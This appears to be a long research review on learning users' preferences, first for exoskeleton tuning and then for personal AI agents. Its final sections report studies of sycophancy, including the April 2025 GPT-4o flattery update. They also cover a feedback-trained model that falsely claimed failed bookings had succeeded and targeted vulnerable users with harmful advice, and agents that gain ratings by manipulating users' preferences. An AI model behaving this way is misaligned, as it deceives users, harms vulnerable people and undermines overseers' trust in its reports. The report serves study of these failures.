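Retuning on a schedule is simple, and the University of Michigan suggested that the touch-screen results could help decide how often to do it. Since learning slows with practice, the intervals should grow. A reasonable plan for an ankle exoskeleton might be to check after 2, 5, 10 and 20 hours of use, then every few months. These numbers are a guess based on how long people took to adapt in the laboratory, and nobody has tested such a schedule.

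The alternative is to wait for evidence of change. Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues (2022), in *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, proposed an algorithm that treats preferences as fixed until a new reading y is too far from the model's prediction:

|y − m(x)| > √ρ · (c(x) + σ)

m(x) is the predicted value for setting x, c(x) is the model's uncertainty about it, and σ is the noise in a reading. √ρ grows slowly with the number of readings, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm low. When a reading crosses the line, the algorithm discards its old data and starts again. It doesn't need to know the rate of drift in advance, and it did better than earlier methods in numerical tests.

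When readings are as noisy as a person's, the rule resets only if a reading is very far from the prediction. If the designer accepts a 10% risk of ever resetting by mistake, √ρ is about 4 after ten readings. Suppose the wearer rates settings out of ten, with a noise level of 0.8 and a model uncertainty of 0.4. A rating would have to miss the prediction by 4.8 points to trigger a reset, so a favourite that used to score 8 would have to score about 3. Brunzema and colleagues also note that the trigger detects change only at the setting the user is trying. If a wearer stays on an old favourite and still likes it well enough, the trigger may never detect that another setting has become better.

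Comparisons need a different trigger, because each answer shows only whether the model's prediction was right, not how far off it was. One option is to count the answers that contradict the model's predictions. If the model gives each prediction an 80% chance of being right, the chance that five or more of the next eight will be wrong is only about 1%. That many would be good evidence that either the person or the model's accuracy has changed.

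Repeating old comparisons is a more direct test because the settings are exactly the same. The best pairs to repeat are ones that the wearer found easy to judge and would answer differently if their taste had moved in the expected direction. If a wearer's repeated answers normally agree 80% of the time and nothing has changed, repeating eight pairs would produce four or fewer agreements only about 6% of the time. Four or fewer agreements would occur 99% of the time if all eight preferences had reversed, and about 68% of the time if only half had.

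A practitioner who sees signs of change could proceed like this:

1. **Rule out temporary causes.** Let the wearer rest, check the fit, and return to the speed and load of the original session.
2. **Repeat eight old comparisons.** If at least five answers agree with the old ones, keep the setting and check again another day.
3. **Reduce the weight of the old answers.** Do not delete them, since some preferences, such as those about timing, may have stayed the same.
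4. **Search again, mostly near the old favourite.** Include a few distant settings in case the change is large.
5. **Compare the new setting with the old one blind.** Switch only if the new one wins, and keep the old one available.

### When the setting shapes the taste

People get used to the device they have, so they adapt to it while it adapts to them. This is called co-adaptation. All of these methods ignore it, because they treat the wearer's preference as something the device measures but doesn't affect.

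Poggensee and Collins saw this in how people moved. The common setting always applied the same torque at the same times, but people gradually changed their ankle movements so that it delivered less mechanical power. The change took about 175 minutes to level off, longer than their energy use did. Once someone has adapted their walking to one setting, another may feel wrong even if they would have preferred it after equal practice. The prosthesis user who asked for changes and then preferred the familiar controller in a blind test may be an example.

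A simple model shows how this could mislead a practitioner. Suppose a wearer would choose 16 newton-metres if habit had no influence, but habit pulls their answer 80% of the way towards the setting they have been using:

reported favourite = 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × current setting

| Setting used for the past month | Favourite the wearer reports |
|---|---|
| 10 newton-metres | 11.2 newton-metres |
| 16 newton-metres | 16.0 newton-metres |
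| 20 newton-metres | 19.2 newton-metres |

Someone who starts at 10 newton-metres will report about 11.2 every month. These answers are stable and close to the current setting, so the drift test detects no change and the setting stays at 10. Even if the practitioner sets the device to each new answer, it will take five retunings to reach 14. Consistent answers alone therefore can't show that a setting suits someone. The same circularity arises when an AI system influences what its users want.

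To test whether habit affects the wearer's preference, the wearer could use a clearly stronger setting for a week, then a clearly weaker one for a week, and report their favourite after each. If the two answers are about the same, habit has little influence. If the favourite shifts towards each week's setting, the wearer should spend more time with several options before choosing. With enough readings, the model could estimate the favourite without habit, but if habit has 80% of the weight in each answer, correcting for it makes every error in the answers five times as large.

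*Modeling and Enhancing Human-Machine Interaction for Accessibility and Health*, a University of Washington dissertation, says that engineers still lack the tools to build personalized interfaces that remain stable with a user who is also adapting. If the interface and the user both change quickly, each may keep reacting to the other's earlier behavior. A cautious design would make small changes, hold each setting long enough for the wearer to adjust, and let the wearer undo a change.

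### Months of use at home

Laboratory studies show that preferences can change within hours and that some adaptation continues for days, but none followed people's preferred settings through months of ordinary use at home. In the five-day training study, each person walked for only about nine hours, which a regular user could exceed in a week or two. The study took about 29 hours of laboratory time per participant, so extending it to several months would be difficult. Its participants were young and healthy, and people with neurological conditions may learn more slowly.

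With home use, a patient's preferences might settle once the device becomes familiar, leaving little to retune. They might also keep changing as the patient recovers, loses strength or starts using the device for new activities, which would strengthen the case for frequent retuning.

As wearers come to prefer stronger assistance, it may also harm them in ways they don't notice. Poggensee and Collins (2024), in *Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users reveal complex mechanisms*, found that strong ankle assistance made muscles at the unassisted joints more active, even though it reduced overall energy use. They recommend studying this over long-term use to prevent overuse injuries. Until someone does, a device that wearers retune at home should have an upper limit on torque, and a clinician should check the rest of the leg for signs of strain before raising that limit.

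## Learning a user's preferences for an AI agent from few answers

Personal AI agents also have to suit one user over months, although they adjust text and actions instead of torque. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots agents to Plus subscribers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them as assistants that learn what matters to the user and help before the user asks. For example, a Dot might notice that a recently bought TV has become cheaper and request a refund once the user approves. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that Dots can now sign in to websites and that Plus subscribers in the US can approve purchases inside ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, presents Dots as rivals to Meta's agent, Muse.

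An AI agent can learn from the user's corrections, choices between drafts and remarks in conversation, and from notes it has stored from earlier sessions. A correction works like coactive feedback. Someone who shortens an email before sending it shows that they prefer the shorter version, and this takes no extra work because they had to make the edit anyway.

Other evidence is ambiguous. A user who sends a draft unchanged may like it or just be in a hurry. Someone who approves a refund request evidently wants the refund, but might have preferred the agent to go ahead without asking. An agent that always asks will get few clues about whether the user wants to be asked.

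### A reward model made of shared components

AI developers often train a reward model on many people's judgements and use it to score responses for everyone. Training a separate one for each user would typically take thousands of answers per person. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, needed far fewer because they wrote each person's reward as a weighted sum:

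r(u, x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(u) · φᵢ(x)

Here x is a response together with the request it answers, φᵢ(x) is its score on component i, and wᵢ(u) is the weight user u gives that component. A neural network learns the components from earlier users' choices. The components are the same for everyone, so a new user's answers only have to determine the weights. The chance that the user prefers one response to another follows the same logistic curve as in LineCoSpar, with the noise level c set to 1.

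The model is close to the linear one Ramella and colleagues used for hip torque, except that a network learns the features instead of an engineer choosing them.

Suppose there are two components, brevity and warmth, each scored from 0 to 1. Before the user answers anything, the weight on each component has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The user then compares three pairs of email drafts.

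| Draft the user preferred | Draft the user rejected | Brevity weight after the answer | Warmth weight after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and cool (1, 0) | Long and cool (0, 0) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Long and warm (0, 1) | Long and cool (0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Short and cool (1, 0) | Long and warm (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0.11 |

The first two answers show that the user likes both qualities, and the third suggests that brevity matters more. The weights in the table minimize:

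−Σ log P(the user's answer) + ½ · (w₁² + w₂²)

The second term penalizes large weights. Without it, the weights would grow indefinitely, because doubling any weights that fit all three answers improves the fit. The model would then predict the user's choices with near certainty after three answers.

The weights also apply to text the user has never seen. Although the user has judged only emails, the model can compare two summaries of a report. A summary that scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth has a reward of about 0.65, and one that scores 0.3 for brevity and 0.9 for warmth has a reward of about 0.31. The model therefore predicts a 58% chance that the user will prefer the first.

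That prediction is only slightly better than a coin toss, which is reasonable because three answers have reduced the standard deviation of each weight only from 1 to about 0.84. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes earlier factorized models for giving each user a single set of weights with no measure of uncertainty. An agent needs that measure to decide whether to ask another question or get on with the work.

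A weighted sum has the same weakness here as it did for hip torque. If the user likes brevity and nothing offsets that preference, the highest-scoring email is the shortest one the agent can write. A learned component could peak at a moderate length, but only if earlier users' choices contained that pattern.

### From simulated users to real people

Shenfeld and colleagues learned their components from users simulated by a language model. Each simulated user had two traits, such as a preference for long or formal responses. Then 28 volunteers each chose between two responses to each of 30 requests. The first 15 choices set the person's weights. In the other 15, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was that response rewritten to suit those weights. The volunteers did not know that the learning phase had ended. They preferred the personalized version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval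 57% to 77%).

This is a good test because it compared the personalized version with a sensible default and was unannounced. It shows that the method works on average but is weak evidence about any one person. Someone with the average result chose the personalized version about ten times out of 15, and a person choosing at random would choose it at least ten times in 15% of cases. As in the exoskeleton trials, participants did not compare their own personalized version with someone else's, so some of the rewritten responses may have been better for everyone.

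*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar weighted sum, but requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. It can therefore represent a user ignoring a component but not disliking it, unless another component scores the opposite quality. The team tested the method on two sets of stored choices from real people. One came from 40 paid workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 choices available for each new worker. The other came from PRISM, a collection of feedback on chatbots from 1,500 people in 75 countries, with about four examples for each new person.

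LoRe predicted 67% of new workers' other choices between summaries, compared with 64% for a single reward model for everyone. On PRISM's choices between chatbot responses, LoRe predicted 71% and the single model 61%. Personalization helped much more with chatbot responses, perhaps because people disagree less about what makes a good summary.

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to read a few of a user's earlier choices and write a response to suit that person, without using explicit weights. The training data contained over a million choices by simulated users. For each simulated user, the model was given some of the choices and had to predict others. The team tested it on 11 questions with 50 people from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. Participants preferred the personalized responses to the original model's 68% of the time.

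All three methods did better with simulated users.

| Method | Measure | Simulated users | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward factorization | Wins against an unpersonalized response | 83% after 10 answers, 85% after 20 | 67% after 15 answers |
| FSPO | Wins against an unpersonalized response | 83% | 68% |
| LoRe | Correct predictions for new users | 93% to 96% after 9 answers | 67% after 50 answers, 71% after about 4 |

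The simulated users were easier partly because, in the LoRe simulation, each user's preferences were a weighted sum of ten reward models, which is the form that LoRe assumes. Real people are also less consistent. If someone's answers match their usual preference 75% of the time, responses that fit that preference in 84% of comparisons would win only 67% of them (0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.25). The methods may therefore serve real people better than the win rates suggest, but estimating how much better requires measuring how often people give the same answer when asked again.

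### Choosing what to ask

An agent can also ask directly about a quality such as tone or detail. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a method that asks five such questions before responding. CAPE first uses other people's complete preferences to learn which preferences tend to go together. It then chooses each question that should reveal the most about the new user's preferences overall, including those it never asks about. If the user rejects a conversational tone, for example, CAPE might ask next about formal definitions.

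The team scored responses on a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. The table gives the average scores over four kinds of task.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Language model trained by trial and error to ask five questions | 69 |
| No questions, assuming the average user's preferences | 76 |
| CAPE with five questions | 81 |

Most of CAPE's score came from group data, and the five questions added about five points. Choosing the questions carefully helped only a little, since six random questions did as well as five chosen ones. Thatte and colleagues had similar results with a powered knee.

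The users were all simulated, and they gave minimal answers. With a more talkative simulated user, the language model trained by trial and error learned to make up things the user had said earlier, and the simulated user accepted these claims. A real user would probably object, so training an agent on simulated users can teach it habits that real users would dislike.

An agent also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. *VISTA* (2026) stops when the best remaining question would provide less than a set fraction of the information the best first question offered. This rule adjusts the number of questions to the person, but it doesn't show whether another answer would noticeably improve the agent's work.

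### Remembering preferences for months

In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents remember how a user wants them to behave, such as when to ask for confirmation. They created four simulated users from anonymized television characters. Each had 14 preferences, with separate versions for work and personal life. The agents worked with each user in 94 ordinary sessions over four simulated months, and five scripted events each changed one preference.

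Agents that searched past conversations for relevant passages chose the right behavior no more often than agents with no memory. Agents that kept memory in files did better, but they applied preferences in the wrong situations. This resembles the pooled exoskeleton model, which recommends the same setting for every walking speed. The mistake matters because about a third of the users' preferences differed between work and personal life.

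The agents also had trouble overriding their default behavior even when the right preference was available. For example, an agent may still write long emails after learning that its user wants short ones. An exoskeleton largely avoids this problem because its motor applies the chosen torque profile.

*HabitusMem* (2026) stores each preference with a note of where it applies and whether it still holds. If the user withdraws a preference, the system marks it as retracted instead of deleting it, which helps the agent recognize the same unwanted idea in different words. Marking a retraction is often better than gradually giving old evidence less weight, because the agent can update as soon as the user says they have changed their mind. Gradual weighting is still useful for changes the user never mentions.

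An agent may need to track many such notes. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) includes 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences in total, about 36 each, and scatters the evidence for these preferences across the users' histories. *HABIT-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can infer habits from weak evidence and recognize when an exception applies or a habit has lapsed.

### How an agent differs from an exoskeleton

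| | Exoskeleton or prosthesis | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Usually one to six known parameters, occasionally 22 | Thousands of possible differences, often reduced to between six and 15 |
| Cost of a query | About 50 seconds of walking, and fatigue | About half a minute of reading, and an interruption |
| Trying an option again | Easy, but the wearer may be more tired or practised | Easy with text, but impossible with an email already sent |
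| Noise | Fading memory of the first setting, fatigue, small differences | Changing tasks, and options that differ in many ways at once |
| Group data | Usually a few dozen people at most | Thousands of people, plus simulated users |
| Explanation in words | Often vague, such as "more push" | Often clear enough to act on |

The agent's extra dimensions are less of a problem if a few of them explain most choices. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with 899 people, who each made 20 choices, either between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. A language model listed reasons for choosing each option and grouped them into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth for films and privacy for dilemmas. A preference model using only these dimensions predicted people's other choices better than one using ten random directions in the same data, by 8.1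 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

Chatbot responses may be harder to describe with a few dimensions. Ten named dimensions captured about 15% of the variation between films or dilemma responses, while 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between chatbot responses. Much of that variation may not matter to anyone, but the figures are a reason not to assume that six components are enough.

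The sessions took a median of 14 minutes for dilemmas and 10 for films, including practice and final ratings, so choosing between two texts is not dramatically quicker than a short walk. The main advantage is that a user can spread the choices over weeks, and many will come up during ordinary work.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that repeated comparisons reveal how strongly someone prefers an option but are hard to get from one person. If an agent shows the same text again, the user may remember their earlier answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. The agent could instead repeat the contrast in a new text, for example by offering two drafts of a different email, one short and cool and the other long and warm.

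Group data are plentiful for language models but not always in the right form. Shenfeld and colleagues needed several people to judge the same pair of responses so that they could separate people's tastes from the quality of the responses. Almost no pair in PRISM was judged by more than one person, so they added judgements from a language model playing the users.

The biggest practical advantage may be that people can explain themselves. In the experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues, two of the three groups saw what the model had inferred from each choice and could correct it. Participants who could adjust each inference on a five-level scale improved the model's predictions by 2.3 percentage points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The corrections helped most when the model had seen few choices.

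Participants in the other group could only keep or remove each inference. These corrections improved predictions by 4.5 points for dilemmas but not for films. The film participants still preferred the corrected profile of their tastes to the uncorrected one. A user's approval of a description is therefore poor evidence that the agent can predict their preferences.

Written instructions may also leave a lot out. Shenfeld and colleagues compared their method with instructions that PRISM participants had written for a chatbot. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalized ones 62% of the time, compared with 77% for responses based on five choices. A language model judged the responses on the participants' behalf, so this is only weak evidence that choices work better than instructions. It makes sense for an agent to use both.

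### Language models that rewrite an exoskeleton's code

*Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* combines the two fields by having language-model agents write the program that controls an elbow exoskeleton. The only participant, a 20-year-old man, curled a dumbbell, lifted a box onto a table and carried a heavy water bag. After each trial, the agent received measurements of his muscle activity, a record of whether he had finished the task, and his comments. It then revised the code or kept it. The researchers tested five models from four families (GPT, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi) and reported results after one round of feedback.

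An agent that can rewrite code can change much more than four torque parameters. One GPT model's first program for the curls felt abrupt on the way up and resisted the arm on the way down. The agent made the assistance weaker and changed when it began and ended, which satisfied the participant. However, the revised program reduced triceps activity by only 21% compared with wearing no exoskeleton, while the first had reduced it by 39%. The agent had been told to reduce muscle activity, and judged by that measurement alone, the first program was better.

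The participant completed 11 of the 15 combinations of model and task with the first programs and all 15 after the feedback, but he was still highly dissatisfied with six. Three of the programs he disliked reduced activity in both biceps while he carried the water bag. The abstract's statement that all four model families achieved effective assistance fits the muscle measurements better than his experience.

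The study had one participant and one round of feedback, so it shows that the loop can work, but not how well it works for people in general. The revised programs also came after the original ones, so practice may explain some of the improvement. One feature worth copying is the separate software that limited the torque to 9 newton-metres, and how fast it could change, regardless of the agent's code.

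### Which tuning methods carry over

**Separable options** carry over directly to agents and should be easier to produce, because an agent can write both options for the purpose, while a device can only offer the settings it has. Shenfeld and colleagues generated pairs of responses that differed as much as possible in whatever the model was least certain about. In simulation, 15 of these comparisons were as informative as more than 40 random ones. But if two texts differ in every way, the agent can't tell which difference mattered to the user, so it is better to make one or two differences obvious and keep the rest small.

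**"No preference" answers** are probably even more useful for agents, because most people have no opinion on most qualities of a text. CAPE's simulated users cared about only two to four of the 15 qualities it could ask about. An answer of "no preference" lets the agent choose freely and stop asking about that quality. But the agent has to use these answers to choose its next questions. On one medical question, the model trained by trial and error asked eight different users the same first three questions, although none of the three was about anything those users cared about.

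**Low-dimensional search** carries over in a modified form. An agent with only six weights to estimate doesn't need to search one line at a time, as LineCoSpar does, because the calculation is already easy. But a fixed set of components can leave out something the user cares about, such as never receiving messages after dinner, and no number of comparisons will then reveal it. If predictions are still poor after 15 or 20 answers, the agent should ask an open question.

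**Using group data while allowing for atypical users** also carries over, and researchers have tested it for AI agents in more detail than any exoskeleton study has. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) simulated students who each asked 24 questions and chose between two tutoring styles for every answer. The system always reserves part of its starting estimate for people unlike any earlier user. After n users, that share is at least 20 / (20 + n), or 50% after 20 users and 10% after 180. The system uses group data only while this predicts earlier users' choices better than learning about each person alone.

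The system removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss compared with showing random pairs, and 27% to 30% when it learned about each student alone. In another simulation, where users had nothing in common, group data increased the loss by 13% without the prediction check and made no measurable difference with it. But the check covers the population as a whole, so an unusual user among ordinary ones still depends on the reserved share and on how quickly their own answers outweigh the group's. Puech and colleagues also warn that an average gain does not mean every kind of student benefits.

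**Blind checks** can also be used for AI agents, with a few changes. Eight comparisons would take about four minutes of reading, and the user could do them during ordinary work. Each should set the agent's personalized response against a good default or, if possible, in some comparisons, against a response written for another user. Labels such as "A" and "B" are not enough if other information reveals which response is which. In the user study in *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), people compared two systems for matching them with a language model. The systems' names were hidden, but before giving their final ratings, people saw each system's cost and details of the model it had chosen, which could easily have influenced those ratings.

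An agent can show its user two plans without saying which is personalized, then carry out only the one the user chooses, since it can't buy two televisions just to compare them. In place of a pair of identical settings, it could write two different drafts of an email using the same weights, because the user would notice if the drafts were identical.

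## When approval is a poor target for an AI agent

A blind check can confirm that a user prefers an agent's responses, but it can't show that they're good for the user. An agent that had learned to flatter someone would probably pass this check, because people tend to like flattery. Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI system says what pleases the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

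Exoskeleton wearers' preferences also diverged from measured benefit, perhaps because the wearers could not feel a typical energy saving. With an AI agent, the two could also diverge because the agent's words can change what the user believes and wants.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Three days after completing the release, the company began to withdraw it. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals together, such as whether answers are correct and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

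OpenAI did not publish the weights of these signals, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose training compares two responses and favors the one with the higher weighted average.

| Response | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Average with 10% weight on thumbs | Average with 50% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

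The flattering response scores higher overall once the thumbs signal has more than about 35% of the weight. The main signal still rates the frank response higher by the same margin, but the thumbs signal now outweighs it.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it decided to launch based on the users' feedback. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

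The update changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. OpenAI also saw cases where the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory generally does this. That possibility matters more for personal agents, which depend on memory.

### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models also sided with the poster 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its own models, so current rates may be lower.

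The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict from Reddit and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In another, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical chatbot. The table shows how the supportive version changed people's answers, compared with the critical one.

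| Answer | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How much they felt in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the response's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People therefore preferred the version that made them less willing to repair a relationship. But the experiments may exaggerate the effect of flattery, because the alternative was harsh. According to the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people feel guilty, rather than flattery making them feel righteous. The team had no neutral version to separate these effects, partly because people often read neutral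 replies as approval.

Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts either. Some participants may have behaved well, in which case the critical chatbot misled them. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm, since outsiders had at least judged the person to be in the wrong.

In the real conflicts, people rated the supportive chatbot only about half a point higher in quality on a seven-point scale, which is less than half the size of its effect on how right they felt. But even a small advantage can matter in training, because training repeatedly favors the higher-rated response.

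Telling people that they are talking to an AI probably won't protect them from its flattery. In the third experiment, the team told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much.

### Ratings before and after regret

Anthropic studied a related problem in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. The study looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, at about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions.

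The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that someone had actually adopted the AI's value judgement or acted against their own values. Some users, for example, sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then immediately regretted it. But the share was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

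Asking for a rating later might therefore reveal that a user regrets sending a message but miss a false belief, because the user doesn't know it is false. This evidence is suggestive at best. The classifier often identified harmful actions by the user's expressions of regret, so we would expect low ratings for those conversations. People who click the rating buttons may also differ from other users, and we don't know how they would have rated a different response.

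A developer can avoid training directly on these ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. Such a model scores an AI's responses during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering response, generated 32 responses to each and used the model to select the best. Stronger selection did not much change how common disempowering responses were. So this model did not reward disempowering responses, as raw user ratings might, but it did not discourage them either.

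### Feeling faster

Users can also misjudge an AI system's benefits when it isn't flattering them. In early 2025, METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, randomly allowing or prohibiting AI tools for each of 246 programming tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

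This error resembles the exoskeleton wearers' difficulty in sensing their energy use, but the programmers had a harder judgement to make. A wearer can try two settings within minutes of each other, while a programmer does each task once, with or without AI, and has to estimate how long it would have taken the other way.

The slowdown itself is out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Ten programmers from the original study took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, but the true savings were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. More recently, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers.

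People can be wrong about a benefit by around 40 percentage points, even after weeks of experience. Gains in speed and value can also differ. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One likely reason is that they used AI for tasks that had become quick but weren't very important, such as making an attractive dashboard for a project that didn't need one. An agent that learned from users' satisfaction with each finished task could encourage more of this low-value work.

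### When an agent can gain by changing the user

People's preferences about AI can change with use, as exoskeleton wearers' preferences do. But an agent trained to earn approval over a long period has an incentive to change them. Suppose that each morning an agent can send someone a balanced news summary, an alarming one or nothing. The person rates each morning out of ten, and one alarming summary is enough to change their taste.

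| Person's taste | Balanced summary | Alarming summary | No summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| After an alarming summary | 2 | 10 | 5 |

Over two days, two balanced summaries earn ratings of 6 and 6, a total of 12, while two alarming summaries earn 3 and then 10, a total of 13. An agent that maximizes its total rating over those days will therefore send the alarming summaries, although the person started out disliking them. Rated by the person's original taste, they would total only 6.

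*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in general. In one example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points at the first step because Bob dislikes the material, but it gains 100 at each later step because he has come to like it, so influencing him yields a net gain from the third step onward.

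An agent that maximized only today's rating would not have the problem in the news example, because a balanced summary gets the higher rating on the first day. But it would have no reason to avoid a misleading headline that earns a click today and makes the reader trust the service less tomorrow.

Another option is to judge everything by the user's original preferences. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the system will try to keep him one, even if he later changes his mind. Judging by his final preferences is worse, because the system can then do anything to him as long as he ends up approving. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either allowed harmful influence or was too cautious to be useful.

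The most cautious objective is to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as the agent doing nothing. In the news example, two mornings without a summary are worth 10 to both versions. Two balanced summaries are worth 12 by the original taste but only 4 by the changed one, so they fall short of 10 for one version. Two alarming summaries also fail, because they are worth 20 by the changed taste but only 6 by the original. No mixture passes either, so the agent sends nothing.

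The ratings alone can't show whether the influence is bad. Someone who hated their first piano lesson and came to love playing would give the same ratings. Many newcomers to ankle exoskeletons also grew comfortable with assistance they had disliked, but researchers could measure how much more energy the devices saved them as they practiced. There is no comparable measurement for a change in someone's taste in news.

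### Learning whom to flatter

Carroll's examples are theoretical, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed experimentally that training on user feedback can produce this kind of behavior. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the ratings of simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and initially behaved well in almost every test.

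In one test, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. After training, the model often claimed the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In another test, the model acted as a therapist. Most of the simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a few were gullible or overdependent and rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encourage those habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer could easily miss this, because a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including none with a vulnerable user.

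The team tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

The researchers designed the users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often. User ratings may also have contributed to sycophancy in a later update to GPT-4o, a real product, although nobody has shown that the updated model targeted vulnerable people.

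Personalization could make it easier for an agent to target a user's weaknesses. Williams's model had to infer them from a short description, whereas a personal agent may have months of notes. If a user keeps choosing the more agreeable of two responses, the methods that learn from few answers will correctly infer that this user likes agreement, and more data would then help the agent flatter the user more accurately.

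### The case for trusting the user

A developer who overrides what users say they want needs a better idea of what is good for them, and often nobody has one. Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their values for themselves. They warn that an AI system can disempower people by replacing their judgement with its own, even if its intentions are good. They also think that relying on guidance is not always harmful. For example, people who use satellite navigation may lose the ability to steer by the stars but still control their own lives.

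The outside measures in these studies are open to dispute too. Cheng and colleagues treated Reddit users' verdicts as the standard for who was in the wrong, and their participants were all in the United States. People in other cultures might judge the same conflicts differently. Sharma and colleagues used an Anthropic model to decide whether a response was disempowering, and found that it sometimes classified responses differently for no apparent reason.

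METR's original trial measured time but not how tiring or pleasant the work was. One programmer in the later experiment compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Such a person might reasonably choose AI even if it saved no time. In the survey, the typical respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, because the answers varied widely and a language model had estimated the salaries with little checking. What workers would pay may also be a poor guide to what the tools are worth, since the value of their work goes to their employers. Still, the answers suggest that people value something about the tools.

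Users also know things about their own work that an average doesn't show. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that AI sped up tasks by about 6% overall, but by 12% on those where programmers had predicted it would save a lot of time. Their predictions indicated where AI would help, even though people in the earlier trial had badly misjudged how much it would help. A manager who banned AI tools because of that trial would also have relied on a result that soon went out of date.

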